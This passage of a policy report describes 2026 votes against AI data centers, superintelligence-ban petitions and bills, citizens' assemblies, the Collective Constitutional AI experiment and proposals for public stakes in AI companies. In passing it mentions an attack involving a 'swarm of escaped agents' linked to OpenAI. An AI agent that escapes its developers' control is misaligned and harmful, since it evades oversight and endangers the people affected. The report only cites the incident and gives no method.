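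In Sprigg Township, Ohio, 53% of voters approved new zoning powers. Residents then asked the township's trustees to use those powers to pause construction of an Amazon data center, but the trustees took no action. Amazon's lawyers gave notice that the company would seek permission under the new rules to continue, according to WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting*.

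In Wilmington, where Amazon wants to build a $4 billion data center, the state Supreme Court kept a proposed data center ordinance off the ballot. One clause would have let people sue data centers for zoning violations, which the city had no power to allow. WYSO's *Wilmington data center ordinance can't be added to November ballot* (2026) reports that the organizers had included a provision to remove any unlawful part, but the court did not address it. Wilmington's voters did reverse four rezoning decisions for land next to the proposed campus.

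Voters in Piqua also removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta data center a year earlier, including the mayor and vice mayor, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Leaders in nearby Union still unanimously approved a data center after the election, at a meeting with no public comment on the agenda. Residents there have begun collecting signatures to recall their own officials, WHIO-TV's *Secretary of State responds to possible recall elections over Union data center* reports.

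### What the exit polls found

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The Cato Institute puts the share at 55% in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. In those states, 55% to 58% of voters thought AI would hurt society.

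Voters could call several issues major, so these answers do not show that AI was most voters' main concern. AI came last in several of NBC's polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centers as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup found that AI ranked tenth of eleven issues.

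Opposition to nearby data centers is much clearer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that large majorities opposed one in their own community, including most Republicans, who still voted mainly for Republican candidates. *How Data Centers Can Survive Future Elections* (Rosado, 2026) puts national opposition at 76%.

The local results may overstate opposition to data centers across Ohio, because measures tended to reach the ballot where a company wanted to build and residents were already organized. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55% of adults across the state opposed data centers in their communities, well below the average vote of 73% for the bans. But a poll by Bowling Green State University found 71% in favor of a temporary ban on new construction, so the wording of the question also matters.

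### Candidates and money

Several winning candidates had campaigned against data centers. In Ohio's Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%. Amy Acton, also a Democrat, won the state's governorship after proposing a "conditional moratorium", under which companies could build if they paid all their utility costs and used union labor. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate moratorium. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, had also been outspoken about data centers, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*.

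If the data center issue moved one Ohio voter in forty from Husted to Brown, it decided the race, because each voter who switches changes the margin by two votes. That is possible, but no exit poll can show it happened. Democratic candidates did well across the country, and Democratic voters were more likely than Republicans to call the issue important. Some of those voters would have chosen Brown whatever he said about data centers. Keith Durkin, who directs the Ohio Northern institute behind the October poll, told FOX 2 Detroit that it was hard to draw a "direct causal line" to candidates' defeats, since concern about data centers was linked to household costs and taxes.

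The industry and its owners spent heavily. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Elon Musk gave $474 million to Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, a record for an individual donor. It also cites an estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, though the estimate comes from Data Center Resistance, a campaign group with an interest in that figure. Republicans still lost their majorities in Congress, and only one of the local measures was defeated. However, Musk had many political aims besides AI, and nobody knows how the votes would have gone without the spending.

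Other AI money went to groups with opposing goals. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. AI companies also gave millions to candidates of both parties in Ohio, The New Republic reports, so Democratic wins were not simply a defeat for the industry's donors.

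### What the new Congress may change

The Democrats who take control of Congress in January are likely to hold hearings before they pass laws. Representative Greg Casar called on election night for the heads of AI companies to testify under oath. Rosado describes two less ambitious bills. The Ratepayer Protection Act would make utilities secure money before construction begins, and a bill by Tim Burchett, a Republican, would deny federal funds to data centers that lack approval under state and local laws. Neither bill would limit how much the industry builds in places that welcome it.

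In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes safeguards. Sanders cited the November results when he renewed his call for a ban. The Cato Institute opposes a national ban and thinks local communities should decide whether to allow data centers. Trump, whose veto the Democrats cannot override, has said that communities that reject them will become "backwards and poor".

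### Whether the votes slow AI or move it

The November votes affected far less capacity than the industry is building. Companies or local reports have given the planned power of five disputed projects:

| Project | Megawatts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Trenton, Ohio | 1,000 | Issue 17 blocks the planned annexation |
| Viridian Partners, Janesville, Wisconsin | 800 | Needs voters' approval |
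| Apex, North Carolina | 300 | Dropped without a November vote |
| Prologis, Trenton, Ohio | 250 | Under construction, with its legal position in dispute |
| Aligned, Pataskala, Ohio | 200 | The city refused it in August, and voters then banned such projects |

The figures for Apex and Pataskala come from FXBG Advance's *AI Data Centers*, which relays a campaign group's list of successes, and the figure for Janesville comes from Ballotpedia. Together the five projects would draw 2,550 megawatts. OpenAI has secured 8,000 megawatts for one planned campus in southern Ohio, due to open in stages from 2028. Amazon's project in Trenton, an eighth the size of OpenAI's campus, is the only one with a published power figure that a November vote clearly stopped. This list is incomplete because many developers publish a cost but no power figure, as Amazon did for its $2 billion plan for Sunbury, Ohio.

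Most Ohio data center projects that already have permits will go ahead, according to WVXU's review of the results. The votes could therefore have a greater effect on the supply of computing power later in the decade than on the models that companies train next year.

Developers can build elsewhere. On December 1, commissioners in Callaway County, Missouri, unanimously approved tax incentives for a two-building data center by Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company. The industry's trade group has warned that tighter state rules could "send us to other states", according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026). Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI* reports that Harwood's mayor signed a secrecy agreement with Applied Digital because he feared that neighboring Fargo would take the project and its tax revenue.

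No published report shows that a project voters rejected in November has moved to a new site, so the evidence that AI development has moved is still mostly threats and expectations. Even a project that did move would be delayed, because the developer would have to find another site with enough power and get new permits before its chips could train anything there. If enough places refuse, the delays will add up even if every project is eventually built.

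Investors took that possibility seriously. FOX 2 Detroit reported that AI stocks lost trillions of dollars in value after the election. Yet Anthropic raised its $81.3 billion from new shareholders sixteen days after the vote, so some investors were still willing to fund AI.

Statewide restrictions would be much harder to avoid than local ones. Texas accounts for roughly a quarter of the data center capacity due to open in the US by 2030, according to an estimate in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. A moratorium there would matter more than all the local votes together, but Hinojosa has not yet taken office, and the moratorium she proposes would last only until the state had stricter rules.

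The volunteer group Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state constitution in 2027 to limit data centers to 25 megawatts. It had roughly 150,000 signatures in mid-November and will probably need more than 459,000, a requirement that rose because of high turnout, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). On January 12, voters in Coweta County, Georgia, will decide whether to stop a $17 billion data center campus and ban all other data centers in the county, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* (2026).

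Even under a national moratorium, companies could build data centers in other countries. The Cato Institute points to Google's announcement of a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. Google may have planned it regardless of the American votes, but the option of building abroad gives some support to Vinge's view that work stopped in one place continues in another.

### Electricity bills or superintelligence

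Most campaigners talked about local concerns. WVXU's environment reporter, Isabel Nissley, found that Ohioans feared higher electricity bills, noise, pollution and heavy water use, and resented officials' secrecy about the projects. Angela Huffman, who organized against a project in Upper Sandusky, says she does not oppose AI in general. These people do not necessarily oppose superintelligence, which pollsters have asked about separately.

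Still, the two concerns overlap. CBS News found that people who think AI does more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who think it will help society were more open to one. Voters had no ballot measure on training runs or the release of models. Someone who fears losing a job to AI, or something worse, can do more about a local data center than about an AI company's decision in San Francisco. If voters reject a data center, no models will be trained there, whether their reason was noise or fear of the singularity.

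Voters' motives affect how they respond when a company returns with a better offer. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of its electricity and infrastructure. An industry group then published a "Good Actor Pledge" with similar promises on power, water and openness. These commitments would not address the objections of voters who do not want the AI itself, but if bills and noise are the main problem, they could win over many voters, and construction would continue at close to its old pace.

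Blocking a data center is also a crude way to make AI safer. A size limit applies both to a company training a frontier model and to one storing hospital records. None of Ohio's 21 measures sets conditions on how a developer tests its models or contains its agents. A delay could give safety researchers more time, but only if developers respond to a shortage of chips by slowing down, rather than by shifting more of their existing chips to training.

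### Who gains and loses locally

A data center can bring a town a lot of money, but estimates vary widely. Crusoe's representative said its agreement with Callaway County would bring almost $100 million in tax revenue over 25 years. A lawyer advising the county cited an analysis in which fire services could receive $227 million and schools almost $500 million over the same period, according to KBIA's *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center* (2026). The larger figures may include property taxes that the agreement does not cover. The head of the local electric cooperative expects its 13,000 members' rates to rise less with the data center than without it, while many Ohio voters feared the opposite.

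Residents of Jerome Township, Ohio, complained of a constant "industrial buzz" from two Amazon data centers. The county had approved ten-year tax breaks that reduced the township's tax revenue. Amazon said it paid $1.1 million in property taxes in the county in 2024 and supported 2,360 full-time jobs there, but did not say how many were permanent jobs in data centers. The township's trustees paused new data center construction for nine months, according to WVXU's *Jerome Township puts pause on new data center development for nine months* (2025).

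The Ohio Chamber of Commerce credits data centers with more than $1 billion in state and local taxes in 2024. WVXU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026) reports that only $260 million of that came directly from the industry. Tax incentives offset part of this direct gain, costing the state at least $150 million a year, according to a report cited by S&P Global (2026).

The burdens of data centers also fall unevenly. Mother Jones reports that companies are more likely to put data centers in communities of color, and traces much of the national opposition to Black-led groups in Memphis that fought pollution from Musk's xAI site. A vote can give residents of such communities a say they did not have when officials negotiated in secret. A town that refuses a data center avoids the noise and keeps its farmland, but gives up the tax revenue.

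Refusing a data center does less to protect residents from higher electricity prices, because neighboring towns often share a grid. If Amazon builds its 1,000-megawatt project a few miles outside Trenton, the city's households could still pay more for power while another community collects the taxes. The National Law Review expects companies that already own data centers to face less new competition and charge higher rents. AI developers could pass that cost on to customers who had no vote in Ohio.

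## Petitions, citizens' assemblies and rules written by the public

Trenton's voters could keep a large data center out of their city, but they had no vote on what AI companies build or how fast. To give the public a say on those questions, campaigners and researchers have collected signatures for a ban on superintelligence, run polls, convened citizens' assemblies and, in one experiment, trained a model on rules that ordinary Americans wrote. The results were almost never binding.

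### A ban with two conditions

The best-known petition is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the launch on October 22, 2025.

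The first signatories differed widely in profession and politics. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and evangelical leaders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatures. By July 2026 there were 71,390, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō.

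The second condition is unusual because the public could refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe. But the statement doesn't specify who would measure public support, in which countries, or how much would be enough. Stuart Russell, who signed, described it as only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". That is partly fair, since the prohibition could end, but a developer that could not meet the conditions would face a ban with no end date.

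No national government is known to have adopted the prohibition, and the companies kept training models. The petition has been more useful to politicians who already wanted to act. Lord Hunt, a member of Britain's upper house, cited it when he argued for a British-led pause in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bills to ban superintelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, until a new Department of AI had enough staff and safety rules in place. Some reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Both bills went to committee. The Hugging Face attack two months earlier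 probably did more to prompt them than a year-old petition.

### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the launch-day list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter of them anonymous. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist.

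The letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option of buying time if AI research began to advance faster than people could understand it, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

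Employees have more power than most petitioners because they can refuse to do the work. The Google engineers who objected to government contracts in 2018 got the company to change which customers it worked for. The 2026 letter contained no such threat. Its signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, so it was partly a request from the industry itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi. Endorsing it required nothing of them until governments had built the tools.

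The letter may still have made it easier for executives to discuss a slowdown in public. Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei published his essay on pacing seven weeks later. Both men had also just learned what a swarm of escaped agents could do, so the letter's effect is hard to isolate. The signatories were addressing the US government, which agreed to talk to China about AI but has announced no tools for pacing it.

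### Britain's parliamentarians and a council in Indiana

The British campaign had a draft law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by the nonprofit ControlAI. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on September 8, 2026. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

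Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence by the damage it could do. A system counts if it could seriously harm national security because it can subvert or displace the human authorities responsible. Most definitions compare a machine with human minds, but under this one a regulator would have to predict what a model could do to a government. Since it might be too late to stop a finished system, the bill would also let the state monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to building one.

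The government refused to back the bill, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would get little further than its second reading, scheduled for November 13.

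Burnham has promised part of what the parliamentarians requested in their letter. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* announced that he would put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda and seek a "Manchester Compact" on four principles, including human control and independent checks on developers. The announcement does not mention a ban. Burnham based his warning on conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of the laboratories, so the letter alone does not explain his promises.

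ControlAI, a small organization, did much of the work behind these signatures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that about three policy advisers started with no contacts in December 2024 and within sixteen months had persuaded 125 parliamentarians to sign an earlier statement on the risk of extinction from AI. This is impressive lobbying, but it isn't evidence of what those parliamentarians' constituents think. Ordinary Britons can sign Woolley's petition on Parliament's website, *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*. The government responds to such petitions at 10,000 signatures and Parliament considers a debate at 100,000, but neither step obliges the government to act.

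One American legislature, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 in November 2026 to prohibit superintelligence, but Mayor Kerry Thomson announced on November 19 that she would veto the ordinance. Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) reports that she did not see how the city would identify violations or what authority it had, and that she worried enforcement might mean monitoring people's private digital activity. Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, conceded that it was unenforceable and hoped other cities would follow. A city can control what a company builds on its land, as Trenton did, but it has almost no way to find out what a model trained elsewhere can do.

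### What the polls measure

Petitions attract people who already agree with them. A poll of a representative sample better shows what the public wants, but the results depend heavily on the options the pollster offers. Three polls from 2025 covered the pace of AI or a ban. Gallup ran one for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a foundation that wants the US to stay ahead in technology, and YouGov ran another for ControlAI. The Future of Life Institute published the third with its statement.

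| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| YouGov, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Support or oppose a ban on developing AI smarter than humans | 60% in favor |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Several policies, from fast, unregulated development to never building superhuman AI | 64% for waiting until it is proven safe or never building it, 5% for fast, unregulated development |

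In a random sample of 2,000, a result of 64% would usually be within about two percentage points of the true figure, but the wording of the question can matter much more. The institute described the status quo as unregulated, so respondents who liked the present pace but wanted some rules had a reason to choose another option. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", according to Hardin. That figure includes everyone who did not pick the option that 5% chose, even people who were unsure and people who wanted fast progress with moderate rules.

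Gallup's result is more persuasive because the question mentioned a downside and the sponsor had no obvious wish to find support for slower development. But about four in five respondents in the same survey thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people want both safety rules and an American lead. The public will therefore appear cautious or competitive depending on whether a pollster mentions only the rules or only China.

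None of the three polls included the difficult question of how much of the American lead people would give up for a given gain in safety. A pollster could measure how much the wording of such a question matters by splitting the sample at random, telling one half that a six-month delay might let China catch up and the other half that it might prevent an accident, then comparing their answers. If the gap were large, politicians should be wary of treating either result as an instruction.

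The exit polls of November 2026 don't show how fast voters want AI to develop either, because someone can expect AI to hurt society and still think that slowing down would make the harm worse. The Pew survey that Townhall cited found widespread distrust of government and companies, so people who want slower development may not agree on who should slow it.

### How a sample of Americans wrote rules for a chatbot

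In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies new ways of making decisions together, tried to let the public write principles for an AI model instead of only answering questions. They called the experiment Collective Constitutional AI because Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution.

The organizers recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They proposed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes, so each person judged only a few dozen statements on average. Polis does not let users reply to one another, which prevents quarrels but also means that participants don't hear arguments that might change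 their minds.

The software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the organizers looked for statements that both groups supported. Polis scores each statement by roughly multiplying the share of one group that agrees with it by the share of the other group that does. Suppose one group has 800 members and the other has 200. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one agree with a statement, it has 76% support overall but scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 70% of each group agree with has less support overall, at 70%, but scores 0.49.

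This protects a minority from rules it dislikes, but leaves out the questions that divide people most. Participants disagreed, for example, about whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty. The constitution included neither answer, so the model's position had to come from something else in its training.

The researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, combined similar ones and reworded the rest as instructions, which left 75 principles. About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public's principles put more emphasis on balanced, objective answers and on accessibility for people with disabilities. They also tended to describe desired behavior, whereas Anthropic's more often described behavior to avoid.

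Anthropic then trained two similar models, one on the public's constitution and the other on the company's own. In the first stage of training, the model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using the constitution's principles. In the second, an AI system picks which of two answers better follows a given principle, and the model learns to produce more answers like the ones picked.

The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias in all nine areas of a test for stereotypes about traits such as age, disability and appearance. It tended to reframe contentious subjects positively where the other model refused to answer. The comparison involved only one model of each kind, so chance in the training could explain some of the difference. The comparison is still good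 evidence that rules from ordinary people need not make a model less capable.

Anthropic decided what to do with the results, and the participants could not contest its decisions. It did not release the model trained on the public's rules as a product. In March 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a long document that its staff had written with comments from outside experts. The participants had written rules only for how a chatbot answers, so they had no influence on when Anthropic trained its next model.

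OpenAI held a similar exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge how its models should respond to difficult requests, then compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Where the public disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI changed some passages and left others as they were. OpenAI alone decided which passages to change, and it explained its decisions.

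### Assemblies and what became of their advice

A citizens' assembly gives people more time to think. Organizers choose participants by lottery so that the group resembles the population. Participants hear from experts, argue in small groups and write recommendations. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) considers such deliberation necessary for some decisions about AI, because many of the people affected know little about the technology.

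Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty randomly selected residents met over three weekends and agreed on nine messages, which the government passed on as a contribution to the EU's plans for the next five years. The European Parliament had approved the AI Act before the panel finished, so the participants were too late to influence the most important European decision on AI.

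An assembly in Taiwan had more effect. In March 2024, the digital ministry brought 447 people together online to discuss deceptive content, including scam advertisements in which AI imitates a celebrity. The participants wanted platforms to verify who was paying for an advertisement and to bear responsibility for scams they failed to stop. That July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law imposing similar duties. The assembly had an easier task because few people oppose action against scams and the ministry already wanted to act. A proposal to delay a popular new AI model would meet much stronger opposition.

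Several companies, including Meta, Oracle and PayPal, also worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to hold a forum on AI agents in 2025. In the lab's forums, a sample of the public usually answers a survey, reads balanced briefings, discusses them in small groups, questions experts, and then retakes the survey. Comparing the two surveys shows what people think once they have considered the subject, which an ordinary poll cannot show. But the forum covered how agents should behave once they exist, and the companies did not have to follow the answers.

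### Being consulted and deciding

These exercises differ mainly in how much power the organizers gave up. The Democracy Levels framework, by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, ranks them by this. At the lowest level, an authority such as an AI company decides alone. At the next, it consults the public before deciding. Above that, it is expected to follow the result of a public process, and at the level after that, it must. At the highest level, the public also controls which questions it decides. By this measure, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Belgian and Taiwanese governments all consulted people, although the Taiwanese government then did most of what they asked.

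Bachmann and colleagues approach the same distinction with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision. They treat an AI system as a function *f*. It takes a request *X* and the stated preferences *P*₁ to *P*ₙ of everyone with a stake, and produces an outcome *Y*:

*Y* = *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ)

If the outcome is always just *f*(*X*), the system treats all these people equally only because none of their preferences affect the outcome. An evaluator could compare outcomes with and without the public's preferences and count how often including them made a difference, or how often it left the participants worse off. A good result would show that the public influenced the system, but it would not show that the public controlled it. The developer ultimately decides what *f* is, and the model reflects this by leaving the developer out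 of the list of stakeholders.

The paper also lists decisions people could make during a model's development, including whether to build a system for a given use at all, what data to train it on, what goals to train it for, how to fine-tune it and whether to release it. Collective Constitutional AI covered only fine-tuning, which affects direction. To influence the pace, the public would need a say in whether to build or release a system.

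One way to provide that is to agree on the conditions for release before development starts. Suppose five groups each name the highest rate of dangerous errors they would accept, and their answers are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 20%. The average is 6% and the median, or middle answer, is 3%. If the last group exaggerates and says 90%, the average jumps to 20% but the median stays at 3%. Bachmann and colleagues therefore recommend procedures based on the median. The finished system would then have to meet the threshold, however much its developer had spent on it.

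*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research which found that most participation in AI informs or consults people, and that most of it happens after developers have made the main design decisions. The paper concentrates on systems that communities adapt from existing models, because no community can realistically take part in training a model that costs over a billion dollars. That focus is sensible for a school or a farm, but it does not change who makes decisions about frontier models.

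### Expertise, borders and the final word

Many decisions about AI are not technical, though critics of letting the public make them are right that most people have never trained a model and cannot tell whether a safety test is any good. An engineer can estimate the chance that a system will fail, but a nurse or a bus driver is just as entitled to say what chance is acceptable. People without formal training have also done technical work in well-organized projects. Elmqvist and colleagues cite one in which such contributors helped build machine translation for more than 30 African languages.

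The objection that the public lacks expertise is stronger for decisions about the pace of AI development than for rules about how a chatbot should behave. Whether a delay makes people safer depends on what researchers would do with the time and how rivals would respond, and experts disagree about both. An assembly would have to rely on the experts who brief it, so whoever chooses them could steer the result. Organizers can reduce this risk by letting opposing sides each pick some of the speakers and by publishing the briefings. Some risk would remain, as it does when ministers and chief executives rely on their advisers.

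Including people from other countries is a harder problem. Americans wrote the rules for the model in Anthropic's experiment, though people in Lagos or Manila might have used it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute complained that AI developers had not been "asking humanity if this is OK." He said his organization had asked, but its poll covered only the United States.

OpenAI's exercise suggests that a worldwide sample is possible, but the organizers must decide how to weight it. In an assembly of 1,000 people that matched the world's population, about 180 would come from India, 42 from the US, 29 from Nigeria and 8 from Britain. The American government would be unlikely to accept such an assembly's verdict on American companies. If every country had the same number of seats instead, a citizen of Iceland would have thousands of times as much representation as a citizen of India.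 It is also not obvious that everyone should count equally, since some people stand to lose much more than others. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council with expert advice should settle these weights, but someone would first have to choose its members.

National decisions about AI already affect foreigners who have no part in them, as Fable 5's users found in June 2026. An assembly that included some foreigners, or at least heard from them, would be an improvement even if its composition were imperfect.

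Changing the sample would not stop the sponsor from ignoring the result. In 2019 President Macron promised that the proposals of a French citizens' convention on climate would go "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or be adopted directly. He later rejected some, and the resulting law weakened others. In Ireland, by contrast, a citizens' assembly examined the issue of abortion in detail and in 2017 recommended ending the constitutional ban. Parliament put the question to a referendum the next year, and 66% voted to remove the ban.

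A citizens' assembly on AI could work the same way. It might recommend how long a developer must wait before using a new model to build the next, and a legislature or the voters could then make the wait compulsory. A company could also promise in advance to follow an assembly's advice. But unless outsiders could enforce the promise, the company could drop it, as Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

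## Proposals to give the public a share in AI companies

Several proposals from 2026 would give the public shares in AI companies, or income from those shares. Unlike a citizens' assembly, which can give people a say in AI but no income, most would give the public little control over what the companies build.

### Why income from AI may concentrate

Most people live mainly on what they earn from work. Each person has one brain and limited hours, so nobody can own ten thousand times as much labor as a neighbor. But capital, such as shares, buildings and machines, can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of public stocks. They expect AI to have even fewer owners, because only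 a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models and each can copy a finished model onto as many chips as it can get.

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to labor and 40 to capital. The richest tenth of people receive 25% of the labor income and 90% of the capital income, so everyone else receives 45 + 4 = 49. If AI doubles output to 200 but labor's share falls to 20%, labor earns 40 and capital earns 160. If the richest tenth still receive the same percentages of each, everyone else receives 30 + 16 = 46, slightly less than before even though output has doubled.

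Labor's share of income may not fall that far. Wages could rise along with output if some essential tasks still need people, and competition could pass much of the gain to customers through lower prices. Shares in AI companies act as a kind of insurance because they would probably gain value if AI replaced workers and its owners kept the profits.

### A fund, a 5% stake and a 50% levy

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns pay for public purposes or dividends to citizens. Thubron (2026) quotes the company's plan in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, which is to give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people with no investments. The fund would buy a mix of long-term assets in AI companies and in businesses that use AI. OpenAI did not say who would pay for them, suggesting only that policymakers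 and AI companies decide this together.

The news site NOTUS reported in June that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about voluntary gifts of shares, and that Sam Altman had first raised the subject with President Trump in 2025. The Financial Times then reported that Altman wanted each of the leading AI companies to give the US government 5% of its equity, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. A company making such a gift spends no cash. It issues new shares to the government, which slightly reduces the part of the company that each existing shareholder owns.

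Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a stake ten times larger. His bill of June 2026 would impose a 50% levy on AI companies, payable in shares (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Sanders argues that the public should own part of AI companies because they built their models from the collective work of writers, artists and other creators. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman met Sanders to discuss public ownership. The two men may agree on the principle, but a 5% holder is a minor investor, while the holder of half the voting shares could block almost any decision and would need the support of very few other shareholders to run the company.

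### What the shares would be worth

If a company is worth *V*, the public owns a share *s* of it through a fund, and the fund pays out a fraction *p* of its value each year to *N* people, each person receives *V* × *s* × *p* / *N* a year. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026. The Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) reported that in November OpenAI sold new shares at a valuation of about $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $1.5 trillion, and had raised only $11 billion of the $30 billion it wanted. The table assumes 342 million US residents and a yearly payout of 4%, and includes an intermediate valuation of $1.4 trillion.

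| Value of OpenAI | Public share | Value of the stake | Stake per resident | Payment per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $852 billion | 5% | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| $1.25 trillion | 5% | $62.5 billion | $183 | $7 |
| $1.25 trillion | 50% | $625 billion | $1,827 | $73 |
| $1.4 trillion | 5% | $70 billion | $205 | $8 |
| $1.4 trillion | 50% | $700 billion | $2,047 | $82 |

Including more companies would raise the payment, but not enough to replace anyone's wages. Adding 5% of Anthropic, at its late-November value of about $1.3 trillion, would bring the yearly payment to about $15 per resident. Stakes of 5% in companies worth $20 trillion altogether would pay about $117. To pay every resident $1,000 a year from 5% stakes, the companies would have to be worth $171 trillion, about 137 times OpenAI's value in November. With 50% stakes, $17.1 trillion would be enough.

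Even the small payments in the table are uncertain. A company without profits has no dividend to pay, and Zuckerman notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to have struggled to make a profit. Without dividends, the fund would have to sell 4% of its shares every year, which would leave it with about two-thirds of them after ten years. The fund would keep its value only if the share price rose by a little over 4% a year. A 50% levy might also lower the share price, and therefore the payments, because investors could fear another levy.

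### What Alaska did differently

Advocates of an AI dividend often point to the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to make the state save at least a quarter of its royalties from oil and other minerals. A state corporation invests the money around the world, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000.

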